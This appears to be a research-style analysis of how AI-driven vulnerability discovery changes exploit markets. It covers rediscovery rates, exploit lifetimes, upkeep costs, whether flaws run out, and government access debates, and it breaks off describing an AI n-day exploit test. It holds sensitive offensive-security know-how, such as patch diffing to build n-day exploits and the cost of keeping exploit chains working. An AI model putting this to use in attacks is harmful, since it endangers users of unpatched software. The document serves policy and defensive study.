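d'Antoine coined the term half-day for a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that its owner must expect someone to find it soon. It is still technically a zero-day, but in her phrase it is already "halfway to n", meaning halfway to being an n-day.

Buyers pay for the months of use they expect from an exploit, so it loses value when they expect the flaw to be found sooner, even if no one has reported it yet. Suppose an exploit is worth $100,000 a month to an intelligence agency while it works. If the agency expects it to last three years, it could pay up to $3.6 million. If it expects three months, it could pay only up to $300,000, even though the exploit works just as well today.

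An attacker and a software maker are likely to find the same flaws if they use similar models, trained on much the same public code and past flaws. d'Antoine adds that many of the best exploit developers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models in skills they used to keep to themselves. Popular products are a natural focus for that training because these experts know them best and so much depends on them. An attacker who asks a leading model to search Chrome for flaws may be using a tool trained for that task, and Google can run the same search.

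Buyers usually can't inspect an exploit before paying for it, so they can't tell whether they or a rival already own the same one. If the supplier used an AI model on another company's servers to find the flaw, that company may have a record of it.

d'Antoine's article is an argument from someone who works in the market, with no measurement of how fast half-days expire. The argument depends on how often separate AI searches turn up the same flaw, and several researchers measured that in 2026.

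### How often AI searches find the same flaw

Software maintainers were the first to notice that different people were finding the same flaws. In April, Lang (2026), an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, told a security mailing list that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before the fixes were public. Lang was supporting another member's argument that maintainers should treat any flaw found by AI as already known. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" on its security list, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. The same month, Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once, while the invalid reports differed from one another.

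A third is well over twice the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but it is one developer's impression of one project, and it includes minor bugs.

The best controlled test covers Windows, whose source code is not public. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search 12 parts of the Windows kernel with no hint of where to look. Of the models' findings, 110 still crashed a version of Windows nine months newer. These came from 70 distinct flaws, only 16 of which were found by more than one model.

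An attacker holding one of the 110 findings, chosen at random, would have had a 51% chance that at least one of the other six models had found the same flaw. This is higher than 16 in 70 because the 16 shared flaws account for 56 of the 110 findings, while the other 54 flaws account for one each. The true overlap may be higher still, since the 110 findings exclude every flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and those were probably easier to find.

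The models often missed flaws in code they had read. In 77 of the 110 cases, another model had read the faulty function by the same stage of its own search but never reported a flaw there. Models also miss flaws they are capable of finding. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two runs of the same model on the same code. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of all the flaws found in either run turned up in both. If the two runs found equal numbers of flaws, the second repeated between about half and nine-tenths of what the first had found.

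Rediscovery is much easier for a model that knows where to look. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap models the files containing 95 flaws that their company's AI had found in open-source projects. The best model found 65 in four attempts. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, mostly in web applications, and none found 11 others, nine of which were in C code. Much of the code in browsers and operating systems is in C and C++, so an attacker's most valuable flaws may also be harder to rediscover.

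An earlier test found less rediscovery. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found and told other models which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. The sample is very small and the models date from May or earlier, but the results suggest that a flaw found with the strongest model may be fairly safe from rediscovery until others have a model as good.

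An attacker's flaw is also more likely to be found the more often others search the software. If each search has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, ten independent searches have a 65% chance of finding it at least once, and fifty have more than a 99% chance. Real searches miss some of the same flaws (nobody found 11 of those in Simecek and colleagues' test), so the chance rises more slowly. But the maker and hundreds of outside researchers can keep searching popular software, and only one of them has to find the flaw and report it.

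### How quickly the Windows flaws disappeared

The Windows test also gives a rough estimate of how long findings keep working. The models searched a version of Windows from December 2025, and Kim and colleagues tried the results on the version from September 2026. Of 248 findings, 110 (44%) still worked. Of the 64 most serious, which looked capable of giving an attacker control of a machine or higher privileges on it, only 10 (16%) did.

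If flaws disappear at a steady rate λ per year, the share left after t years is e^(−λt), and the average life is 1/λ years. With 44% left after nine months, λ is about 1.1 and the average life is about 11 months. For the serious flaws, λ is about 2.5 and the average life is about five months.

Five months is far below RAND's 6.9 years, but the two figures cover different kinds of flaws. The five-month figure is for flaws that AI can find, while RAND's is for flaws that a skilled team had found by older methods. The group of serious flaws is also small, and a flaw that several models found counts several times. Up to 27 of the 248 findings may have come from models that had seen Microsoft's fix in training. Excluding them raises the overall average from 11 months to about 13.

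Microsoft fixed most of the flaws the models found, but the models found only a minority of the flaws Microsoft fixed. Kim and colleagues traced 228 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in the same components over the nine months, and the models' findings matched 58 of them. A software maker draws on its own staff and tools and on reports from around the world, while an attacker may have one team and one or two models. That helps explain how an attacker could lose most of the serious flaws it holds to fixes within a year, even though two AI searches often find different ones.

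### The cost of upkeep

An attacker who wants to keep an exploit chain working has to replace each part when it stops working. If part i fails λᵢ times a year and costs Cᵢ to replace, the yearly upkeep is the sum over all the parts:

Upkeep = λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ + λ₃C₃ + …

The table applies this to a chain of three identical parts. The costs and lifetimes are illustrative, except for the five-month lifetime, which comes from the serious Windows flaws.

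| Cost of each part | Average life | Losses per part per year | Yearly upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3 years | 1/3 | $1 million |
| $50,000 | 1 month | 12 | $1.8 million |
| $50,000 | 3 months | 4 | $600,000 |
| $50,000 | 5 months | 2.4 | $360,000 |
| $1 million | 5 months | 2.4 | $7.2 million |

If parts become twenty times cheaper but last only a twentieth as long, the attacker saves nothing. At $50,000 a part, maintaining the chain costs the same as in the first row if parts last 1.8 months, or about eight weeks, and AI saves the attacker money only if they last longer. The five-month estimate is above that break-even point, but it comes from the Windows kernel and may not hold for Chrome or the iPhone.

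The last row describes an attacker who pays the old price for an exploit chain that lasts only as long as the new lifespan. The attacker has gained nothing from AI, and other people's use of it has made the chain about seven times as expensive to maintain.

A million dollars is near the top of what DeSombre Bernsen's interviewee said a final customer may pay for one good bug. XBOW's three-flaw Chrome chain cost about $46,000, so $50,000 for each part leaves room for failed searches, testing and harder targets. An attacker who buys parts may not see that saving. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that an exploit's price also depends on how scarce and exclusive it is, so the price doesn't have to fall as fast as the cost of making it.

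The exploits in a chain differ in price and lifespan, so the cheapest can cost as much per year to maintain as the most expensive. Suppose a browser exploit costs $50,000 and lasts three months, while a kernel exploit costs $400,000 and lasts two years. Replacing each one as it expires costs $200,000 a year.

Tierney and colleagues made a similar calculation for the Marine Corps, using prices from before AI changed the work. They estimated that keeping at least five cyber capabilities working for five years would cost about $125 million to $375 million, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each. They priced an exploit at $632,500 to $1.88 million, based on the broker Zerodium's public offers. Their total also includes the software that stays on a machine after the break-in, which they assumed costs four times as much as an exploit. If exploits lasted only from one minor software update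 to the next, they estimated that the Marines would need to buy 200 capabilities instead of 100, and the highest estimate would rise to about $625 million.

### How often the chain is ready

An attacker also has to wait for replacements, and the chain doesn't work in the meantime. A part with an average life of 1/λ and a replacement time of R works for 1/λ years, then is missing for R years, and so on. The share of time it works is:

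(1/λ) ÷ (1/λ + R) = 1/(1 + λR)

The whole chain works only when every part does. If the losses are independent, its availability is the product of the parts' availabilities. For a three-part chain:

| Average life | Time to replace | Each part works | Whole chain works | Average run without a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 months | 86% | 63% | 1 year |
| 1 month | 1 week | 81% | 54% | 10 days |
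| 3 months | 1 week | 93% | 80% | 1 month |
| 5 months | 1 week | 96% | 87% | 7 weeks |
| 5 months | 6 months | 45% | 9% | 7 weeks |

The first two rows have similar availability, but an attacker would experience them very differently. With the older exploits, the chain works for about a year and then may be unavailable for six months, while with one-month lives it breaks about every ten days and is usually working again a week later. Frequent, short outages may be acceptable to a police supplier with a queue of seized phones, since the phones can wait, but they are much worse for an agency that needs to reach a target on the one day he connects to a hotel network.

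In the last row, the attacker has no working chain more than 90% of the time. Its yearly cost would also be about $3.3 million, rather than the $7.2 million in the previous table, because it can't lose a part that is already missing. The same correction lowers the cost in the other rows by at most about a fifth.

The one-week replacement time is optimistic. XBOW built its chain in six days, but only after months of practice, and Calif's first Chrome chain took three months of part-time work. If each part lasted three months and took three months to replace, it would work half the time, and the whole chain would work only an eighth of the time.

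### Spares, shared losses and late discovery

In 2017, RAND advised attackers to hold a few flaws for each important product, and spares do raise availability a lot. But a spare can expire before the attacker uses it, so keeping one for every part doubles the cost of upkeep. If each part lasts one month, that cost rises from $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year.

Spares help much less when a single fix or new protection breaks both versions of a part. The last column of the table shows the results if this happens in half of all losses.

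| Average life | Time to replace | No spares | One spare per part, independent losses | One spare per part, half of losses shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 months | 63% | 94% | 77% |
| 1 month | 1 week | 54% | 90% | 70% |
| 3 months | 1 week | 80% | 98% | 89% |

Shared losses have the opposite effect when they hit different links of the same chain. If one update always removes all three parts together, and the attacker can replace all three in the same week, the chain whose parts last a month each works 81% of the time instead of 54%. The attacker needs all three parts, so losing them together causes one interruption instead of three. Upkeep is no lower, because the attacker still has to replace just as many parts.

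The calculations also assume that the attacker notices each loss at once. That is realistic when a public update breaks an exploit, because an AI agent can test the chain against every new version on the day it comes out. It is less realistic when a defender has quietly learned to recognise the attack. Any delay adds to the replacement time. If the attacker takes a week to notice, the chain with one-month lives works only 32% of the time.

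Attackers are also unlikely to lose exploits at a steady rate, because other makers may follow Mozilla in fixing hundreds of flaws at once whenever a stronger model comes out. An attacker could then keep a chain for several months and lose every part and most of the spares in a single week. The upkeep formula still gives the right average over several years if λ includes those weeks, but the attacker would need enough people and computing power to rebuild everything at once. Whether each new model will keep finding as many flaws depends on how many are left.

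## Whether heavily searched software will run out of usable flaws

An attacker can keep replacing lost exploits only while there are flaws left to find. If a browser still contains hundreds of usable flaws, losing a few each month only adds to the attacker's expenses. But when only a handful are left, the attacker may soon be unable to build a new exploit chain, however much they spend.

Green (2026), in *Everything is about to “go dark”*, expects major software to reach that point soon. Matthew Green is a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, and his blog post of 14 August makes an argument in four steps:

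1. AI will find most of the flaws in major software that an attacker could use from a distance.
2. Software makers will fix those flaws faster than programmers add new ones.
3. Within about two years, police and intelligence agencies will therefore lose much of their access to well-maintained devices and programs.
4. Governments will respond by demanding that companies build access into their products.

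Green thinks the number of useful bugs is limited, and that within two years the best-known programs will probably have hardly any left that can be exploited remotely, though he doesn't expect anyone to find every bug. He doesn't estimate how many flaws remain or how fast vendors fix them, so the two-year figure is an informed guess. TechCrunch's *How AI could make it harder for governments to use hacking tools* covered the argument at the end of August, and ThreatCluster's *AI Threatens Government Hacking Capabilities Amid Vulnerability Decline* (2026) describes the experts' reactions as mixed.

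The first two steps don't fully support the third. They concern flaws that an attacker can use remotely, but police often have the suspect's phone. Green's own examples of police tools include GrayKey, which unlocks seized phones. Apple could remove every remote flaw from the iPhone and still leave a way to unlock a seized one. Losing the remote flaws would therefore hinder police much less than an intelligence agency that wants to read a foreign minister's messages.

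### Few flaws or practically endless ones

The debate over the supply of software flaws long predates AI-assisted discovery. In 2014 Dan Geer, an American security expert, asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing ten flaws halves an attacker's options if a program has 20 usable ones, but makes almost no difference if it has 20,000. In the second case, the maker would do better to spend its money on containing the damage.

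*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, was an early attempt to measure whether software runs out of flaws. It examined seven and a half years of the history of OpenBSD, the operating system in which Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old bug. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had already been in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws declined slowly, which suggested that the supply was finite and shrinking.

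Twenty years later, Anthropic's search of OpenBSD produced several dozen findings. The earlier decline may have been real, but people were also running out of flaws they could find with the tools they had. Reports can drop because fewer flaws remain or because existing tools can't find the rest, so the newer evidence is hard to interpret too.

OpenSSL, the encryption library, still contained flaws in January 2026, even though companies and volunteers had checked it closely since the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. That month its developers released fixes for twelve flaws at once, all found by AISLE, a company that makes AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Some had been in the code for more than twenty years. The developers rated only one of them as high severity, so the release is better evidence about the supply of flaws in general than about the supply of flaws an attacker would pay for.

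Claude Opus 4.6 had already found 112 bugs in Firefox when a stronger model, Mythos Preview, found the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in April. The two totals count slightly different things, and Anthropic and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but there was no sign that Firefox was running out of flaws to find.

The Mythos scan in May found almost nothing in curl, a small and unusually clean data transfer program. The November scan led to one of curl's worst flaws in years, so the May result was a poor guide to what a later scan would find.

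A group of agents can also keep finding flaws if they share what they learn. In an experiment described by PentesterLab (2026), Anthropic gave 45 agents their own machines, a common forum and 15 open-source projects to search. The agents could specialise, share tools, check each other's findings and move to whatever looked promising. They kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. Agents that worked separately on assigned projects found largely different vulnerabilities.

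If the group had been close to finding all the flaws in those projects, the later hours should have turned up fewer than the earlier ones. The small overlap also suggests that the group was not close, because two thorough searches of a program with few flaws left would mostly find the same ones. But open-source projects vary widely, and most have had far less attention than Chrome or the iPhone's operating system.

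### An estimate for Windows

The test by Kim and colleagues on the Windows kernel allows an estimate of how many flaws are left in one heavily searched product. Microsoft fixed 228 flaws in the 12 components over nine months. The AI models had found 58 of those, or about a quarter, and another 70 distinct flaws that Microsoft had not fixed. If the models also found a quarter of the unfixed flaws, about 275 remained unfixed in September, down from about 500 at the start.

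Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The method underestimates the total if some fish are easier to catch than others. Some software flaws are probably easier to find than others, too. The models probably found a larger share of the flaws Microsoft fixed than of the ones it missed, so more than 275 may be left.

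By this estimate, Microsoft removed about 45% of the flaws in nine months. If it kept removing that share every nine months and nobody added new flaws, a fifth would be left after two years, or about 100 flaws in 12 components.

Most of those flaws would be of little use to an attacker, and the serious ones disappeared much faster. If the most serious flaws the models found kept disappearing at the same rate, fewer than one in a hundred would survive two years, which is close to what Green predicts. But this rate is based only on flaws that an AI model had already found. Serious flaws that current models miss could last much longer, and the rate may slow once Microsoft has fixed the easiest ones.

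Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, estimates that there are about 20 unreported flaws for each reported one. An unreported flaw may be one that nobody has found, or one that somebody has found and kept secret.

How long a supply that large would last depends on how fast developers fix the flaws. If Kashfi's ratio applied to the 271 Firefox flaws, about 5,400 would remain. Fixing them would take Mozilla more than 30 years at its usual pace before April, which was under 14 a month, but 20 months at 271 a month, the rate of its best month. So Kashfi could be right about the number of flaws and Green could still be right about the date, provided that Mozilla could sustain the faster rate for all 20 months.

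### How to tell whether flaws are running out

The best test would measure how many usable flaws a fixed amount of searching finds in unchanged code. Researchers could freeze one version of a browser engine and search it several times with the same model and budget, counting only new flaws each time. They would then switch to a stronger model with the same budget.

The switch matters because a model may stop finding flaws while plenty remain. The numbers here are invented, but they show the two patterns to look for:

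| Search of the same code | Flaws are running out | Only the older model has run out |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, first search | 40 | 40 |
| Older model, third search | 5 | 5 |
| Stronger model, first search | 6 | 60 |

The Firefox results look more like the right-hand column, but Anthropic and Mozilla did not design the work as a test. Green's first premise would be well supported if the next two or three generations of models found almost nothing new in the frozen code. If each generation found another few hundred flaws, attackers would still have many to exploit.

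To test whether software is running out of usable flaws, researchers should repeat the search with the same model, not just count flaws per dollar. Xint's price for finding one flaw in V8 fell sharply in two months because the models improved, and an improvement like that could hide a rapid fall in the number of flaws left. An open-weight model would work well because researchers can keep its files and run it again years later. They should also count only flaws that lead to a working exploit, because a search can go on finding harmless mistakes long after the useful ones have gone.

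The age of newly found flaws would be an easier indicator to check. A program's change history usually shows when a mistake entered the code, so anyone can check how old the flaws fixed this month are. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was still finding flaws more than 15 years old. If makers are eliminating the remaining old flaws, discoveries of that age should become rare, and most new reports should concern code written in the last year or so.

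### Why more searching may help attackers first

Even if the number of flaws is finite, attackers may do better at first and worse later. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines what happens when both sides in a conflict put in more effort. In its simple models of land invasions and of attacks on software, extra effort by both sides favours the attacker when both are doing little and the defender when both are doing a lot.

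A simplified version of the software case shows why. A program has N flaws, and the attacker and the maker each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The maker fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then use the flaws that it found and the maker missed:

Usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

When both sides search very little, the attacker finds few flaws, but the maker is unlikely to find the same ones. When both search almost everything, they both find nearly all the flaws. The attacker does best when each side finds half. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws. The last column assumes instead that the maker fixes only half of what it finds before the attacker can use it.

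| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the maker fixes all it finds | Usable if the maker fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 70% | 21 | 46 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the last column, the attacker's number of usable flaws never falls. If the maker fixes a share f of its findings in time, the attacker has N × p × (1 − fp) usable flaws, a total that peaks when p reaches 1/(2f). If f is one half or less, the total keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. Extra searching by both sides can therefore reduce the attacker's total only if the maker fixes more than half of what it finds in time.

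An attacker also needs only one working flaw in each layer. If a layer has 100 flaws, the attacker and the maker each find 99% of them, and the maker fixes all it finds, the attacker is left with one usable flaw on average and a 63% chance of having at least one. If an attack has to get through three such layers, the attacker has a 25% chance of having a usable flaw in every layer, which is a serious setback but still makes access possible.

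The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that programmers never add new flaws and that both sides search equally well, though a maker usually has the source code and can draw on reports from outside researchers. It also assumes that the flaws one side finds don't depend on which flaws the other side finds. If the attacker and the maker use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the attacker will be left with fewer than the table shows. But if the attacker's model can detect a type of flaw that the maker's model misses, the attacker can keep using those flaws however hard the maker searches.

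### Finding flaws faster than makers can fix them

In the spring of 2026, many software makers were finding flaws much faster than they could fix them. In a story republished by Techdirt, ProPublica's Renee Dudley and Doris Burke describe a mid-May meeting at Microsoft about the flaws Mythos Preview was finding in the company's code. One slide listed 90 critical and 141 important flaws from April alone in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents and working together. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up.

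Microsoft fixed about 25 flaws a month in the Windows kernel components that Kim and colleagues studied. At that pace, SharePoint's engineers would need nine months to fix the flaws found in April, and nearly four months for the critical ones alone. Microsoft can move more engineers to SharePoint, but the backlog would disappear only if the model also stopped finding new flaws.

Open-source projects had the same problem with fewer staff. Microsoft got early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April so that selected organisations could search important software before attackers had similar tools. By May, Glasswing had disclosed 530 high-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

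As of May, 14% of the 530 reported flaws had been patched, far below the half that makers need to fix in the simplified model. But the same article says serious flaws take about two weeks to patch on average. Both figures can be right if many of the reports were very recent, or if the average covers only flaws already fixed. In either case, the share patched by the end of the year would be a better guide than the share in May.

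The delay hurts defenders only if attackers learn of the same flaws in the meantime. In May most attackers had no model as good as Mythos Preview, so restricting access to it gave software makers some time to fix the flaws. That advantage shrinks as comparable models become public. A long list of serious, unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, since an attacker who had it would not need to search.

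Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro argue in their paper on "bugonomics" that the capacity to repair software is now what limits security. A software maker has to reproduce the flaw, understand it, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything customers depend on, and release it. AI can help with each step, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the result.

False reports take time away from repairs. Michigan Public (2026) reports that curl received 185 reports in 2025, twice as many as the year before, and that fewer than 5% described real security problems. Daniel Stenberg's curl team found and fixed fewer vulnerabilities that year than in 2024. The reports improved in 2026, but people still have to read them. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes the large number of findings as a reminder of how little money most open-source projects have.

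Large companies have money, but their procedures can slow them down. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, points out that attackers can use an AI model without approval from a change board or a budget for the next financial year. His main example is a Windows XP machine that still runs in an airport because other old software depends on it. Green's forecast excludes such machines because it covers only well-maintained products. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser, similarly warned at a Google conference that finding flaws solves only part of the problem and that poorly maintained software may become the biggest risk (TechCentral.ie, *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse*, 2025).

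Green's second premise is therefore much more likely to hold for Chrome and the iPhone than for software in general. Google and Apple can pay for as many engineers and as much computing as the work needs, and they can send a fix to most users within days. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, expects the process to take longer than Green's two years. Microsoft's backlog supports her, since one of the world's richest software companies was still behind on one product after a month of searching. Two years seems short for "major software" as a whole, though it may be enough for a few of the most heavily defended products.

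### New flaws in new code

Makers also have to keep up with the flaws that programmers add. If programmers add b usable flaws a year and each one lasts L years on average before somebody fixes it, the program will settle at about b × L flaws. A program that gains 20 usable flaws a year, each lasting five months on average, will have about eight at any time. AI can lower that number by finding flaws sooner. But if AI also leads programmers to write twice as much code of the same quality, the maker has to find and fix flaws in half the time to keep the number from rising.

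Lawfare treats it as an open question whether AI-written code contains more flaws than code written by people, fewer, or different kinds. Green's critics point to companies that use AI to release features quickly and carelessly. Green expects software makers to scan code with AI before any person sees it, which would remove many flaws before an attacker can use them.

Thomas Ptacek, the security researcher, agrees that a lot of new code will be bad but doubts that this will help agencies much. In an online discussion of Green's post, he wrote that access to phones generally depends much more on flaws in the platform (the operating system and other low-level code) than on flaws in ordinary apps. A badly written shopping app may leak its customers' addresses, but it gives an attacker little help in taking over the phone. Platform code changes slowly, and he expects AI to bring it more fixes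 than features. Apple and Google also already have teams whose job is to protect it.

Ptacek's point applies better to the kernel than to the browser. Browser engines are also part of the platform, but their developers keep adding features to make web pages faster and more capable, so attackers might still find new ways to break in through the browser for years.

But an attacker who wants a full chain needs every part of it. If Apple nearly empties the kernel of usable flaws, a steady supply of browser flaws won't get the attacker past the sandbox and into the rest of the phone. Makers can therefore stop remote chains by removing the usable flaws from just one layer that every chain must cross. Green's forecast for phones is thus more plausible than his phrase about major software running out of flaws suggests.

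Attackers would look for a way around that layer. Ptacek thinks agencies may eventually turn to flaws in apps, since a messaging app already holds the messages they want. He expects agencies to concentrate on a couple of very popular apps, which their makers could then harden too.

Software makers can also reduce the supply of usable flaws by removing whole types of flaw. Rewriting an old component in a memory-safe language, for example, prevents many memory errors that nobody has found yet, so the maker doesn't have to find and fix each one before an attacker does. Cable, who had worked on a US government paper about secure software design, said at a 2026 conference that nearly all the vulnerabilities AI models find belong to familiar types (AI Engineer, 2026). If models began finding mostly unfamiliar types, removing the familiar ones would lose much of its value.

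### Pressure for built-in access

Green worries most about what governments will do if they lose access. He thinks exploits have relieved pressure in a dispute that began when Apple and others encrypted phones and messages. Apple began encrypting iPhone storage with a key derived from the user's passcode in 2010 and launched encrypted messaging in 2011. By 2016, nearly a billion WhatsApp users had encrypted messages and calls by default.

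The FBI's director, James Comey, started a campaign called Going Dark in 2014 to press companies for access to encrypted data. Two years later, the FBI ordered Apple to help open a locked iPhone that had belonged to a gunman in a terrorist attack. Apple refused, and the dispute ended when an outside company found a way to hack the phone. For the next decade, Green writes, agencies kept asking for built-in access but with less urgency, because they could buy hacking tools when they needed them badly enough.

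Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, expects the demands to return in earnest if those tools stop working. He notes that agencies would then be competing with the same kinds of AI systems that software makers use to remove the flaws.

History supports part of this argument. The FBI's case against Apple lost its purpose once someone could open the phone. But governments have also demanded built-in access while exploits were easy to buy. In early 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its encrypted backups, as Green described at the time in *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K*. The reported order would have required a general ability to read encrypted material, not just access to one person's account. An exploit is a poor substitute for that, because each use costs money and risks exposure. A shortage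 of exploits would add to the pressure for built-in access, but governments that want access to everyone's data have other reasons to demand it.

Apple responded by withdrawing the encrypted backup feature in Britain. British users lost the protection, but Apple did not have to weaken it secretly for users elsewhere. Green argued that complying would have been disastrous for Apple, because China and others could then have asked for the same thing.

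AI also affects the kind of access a government can realistically demand. A company could secretly add a deliberate flaw, but that flaw would be exposed to the same AI searches as any accidental one. Green thinks secret access for spying on other countries may have gone unnoticed before AI and will probably be less productive now. In 2025 he warned that a separate British version of Apple's system would have attracted researchers who take software apart to see how it works. AI agents can now do much of that work on products whose source code is secret.

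The alternative is an open arrangement in which the company or the government holds a key. Searching for flaws cannot remove this kind of access, because the product is working as its maker intended. An intruder would try to steal the key, bribe somebody who holds it or take over an official's account. Better software would not help much against that, and the same key might open millions of phones.

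Agencies may also find other ways in. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) covers an Axios report about talks between AI companies and the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking agency. If AI did break widely used encryption, agencies that could intercept a message might read it without breaking into the phone. According to the report, the NSA's oversight of unreleased AI models also works like "a secret regulatory regime". If the government chose to use that position to search Chrome with a new model before Google did, it would have a head start on any flaws the model can find.

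Ptacek thinks people who care about encryption may be disappointed if the matter comes to a vote, because ordinary voters ten years from now may not share their priorities. Green has no plan to prevent that. He expects built-in access to hurt mainly the countries that demand it, since other governments could stop using American software while Americans kept using products their own government had weakened.

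## When attackers need zero-days and when they do not

A shortage of zero-days hurts attackers only if they have targets they can't reach any other way. Their reliance on zero-days is the share of their targets for which this is true.

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to get into 100 offices. Sixty of them install updates slowly, so an n-day is enough. In another 25, the agency can steal a password, trick an employee or go through a supplier. Only a zero-day will work on the other 15, so the agency's reliance on zero-days is 15%.

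The number of zero-days the agency uses can be very different from its reliance on them. It may need only one if all 15 offices run the same gateway. If AI makes zero-days cheap, the agency may use them on 50 offices because that is quicker than stealing passwords, but its reliance is still 15%. Public data count the zero-days that attackers were caught using, but outsiders can't tell how many of those attacks would have succeeded without one.

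How much an attacker relies on zero-days also depends on how freely it can choose its targets. A criminal gang that finds one company too hard to break into can attack another, so it hardly needs zero-days. A spyware company whose customer names one person with an up-to-date phone has far fewer options. NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-days and switched between them as patches came out, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*.

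### What Google counted

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) tracks disclosed flaws and attackers' use of them from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) summarises the results in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but that was still 141 flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The average number of zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11.

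Google's analysts think n-days account for most of the growth, not "a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*). They suggest that attackers find it easier to have AI study patches, announcements and published demonstrations than to search for new flaws.

The totals only partly support this. Google's earlier review counted 90 zero-days in 2025, so the other 37 exploited flaws that year were presumably n-days. Eleven zero-days a month would make 88 in the first eight months of 2026, which would leave 53 n-days.

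| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 7.5 | 11 |
| N-days | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Total | 10.6 | 17.6 |

By this estimate, attackers' use of n-days more than doubled while their use of zero-days rose by about half. But each type accounts for roughly half of the total growth, or about 3.5 added flaws a month.

Google's total leaves out many n-days, however, because it covers only flaws that became public and came under attack within the same period. A flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2026 would not count. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, lists 674 flaws that were first catalogued as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. That is nearly five times Google's figure, though attackers may have been using some of them for years. In the first week of September, decoy computers were still recording attempts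 to use flaws published in 2017 and 2018.

The counts also don't reflect the number of victims. A zero-day that an agency uses on one ministry counts once, and so does an n-day that criminals use on ten thousand websites. If Google could count break-ins instead of flaws, n-days would probably make up a much larger share.

Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day figures may change as analysts discover past incidents, so the 2026 numbers could still rise.

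The 0.23% figure is a poor measure of how active attackers are. More organisations can now register flaws in the official catalogue, so disclosures can grow even if programmers make no more mistakes than before. The percentage would then fall even if attackers were just as active.

The change in the type of flaw attackers use is more informative. In 2025, attackers used 28 flaws that Google rates as high-risk. In the first eight months of 2026, they used 75, about four times as many per month. Google rates a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it has a serious, direct effect and faces no major obstacle. It expects exploits for such flaws to work reliably and on a wide scale.

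Attackers exploit some flaws that defenders found and disclosed. An AI agent from Hacktron found one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days.

More attackers may also start exploiting a flaw after the vendor has patched it. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report from Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, describes a flaw in SAP's business software that at least four groups probably used as a zero-day in early 2025. After SAP released a patch in April, six more groups began exploiting the flaw on unpatched systems.

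### How a patch reveals the flaw

An attacker who wants to exploit an n-day can start from the patch. A security update usually changes only a small part of a program, so comparing the old and new versions shows where the developer found a problem, and often what the problem was. For example, if the new code checks the length of text before copying it, the old code probably copied text of any length. The attacker then looks for an input that makes the old version fail but not the new one. This is harder with closed-source software, because the attacker has to compare two compiled programs.

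Until recently, writing an exploit for a patched vulnerability was slow work for specialists, which gave users time to install the fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch in 2017. They also cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

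### Anthropic's test with recent patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much faster AI models could do this. They gave six models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and the versions of the engine from before and after each fix. The models also saw Mozilla's severity ratings, but had no internet access and no description of how to trigger the flaws.

Each model first had to produce an input that crashed only the old version, then turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret the engine should have protected. The researchers ran each task three times.

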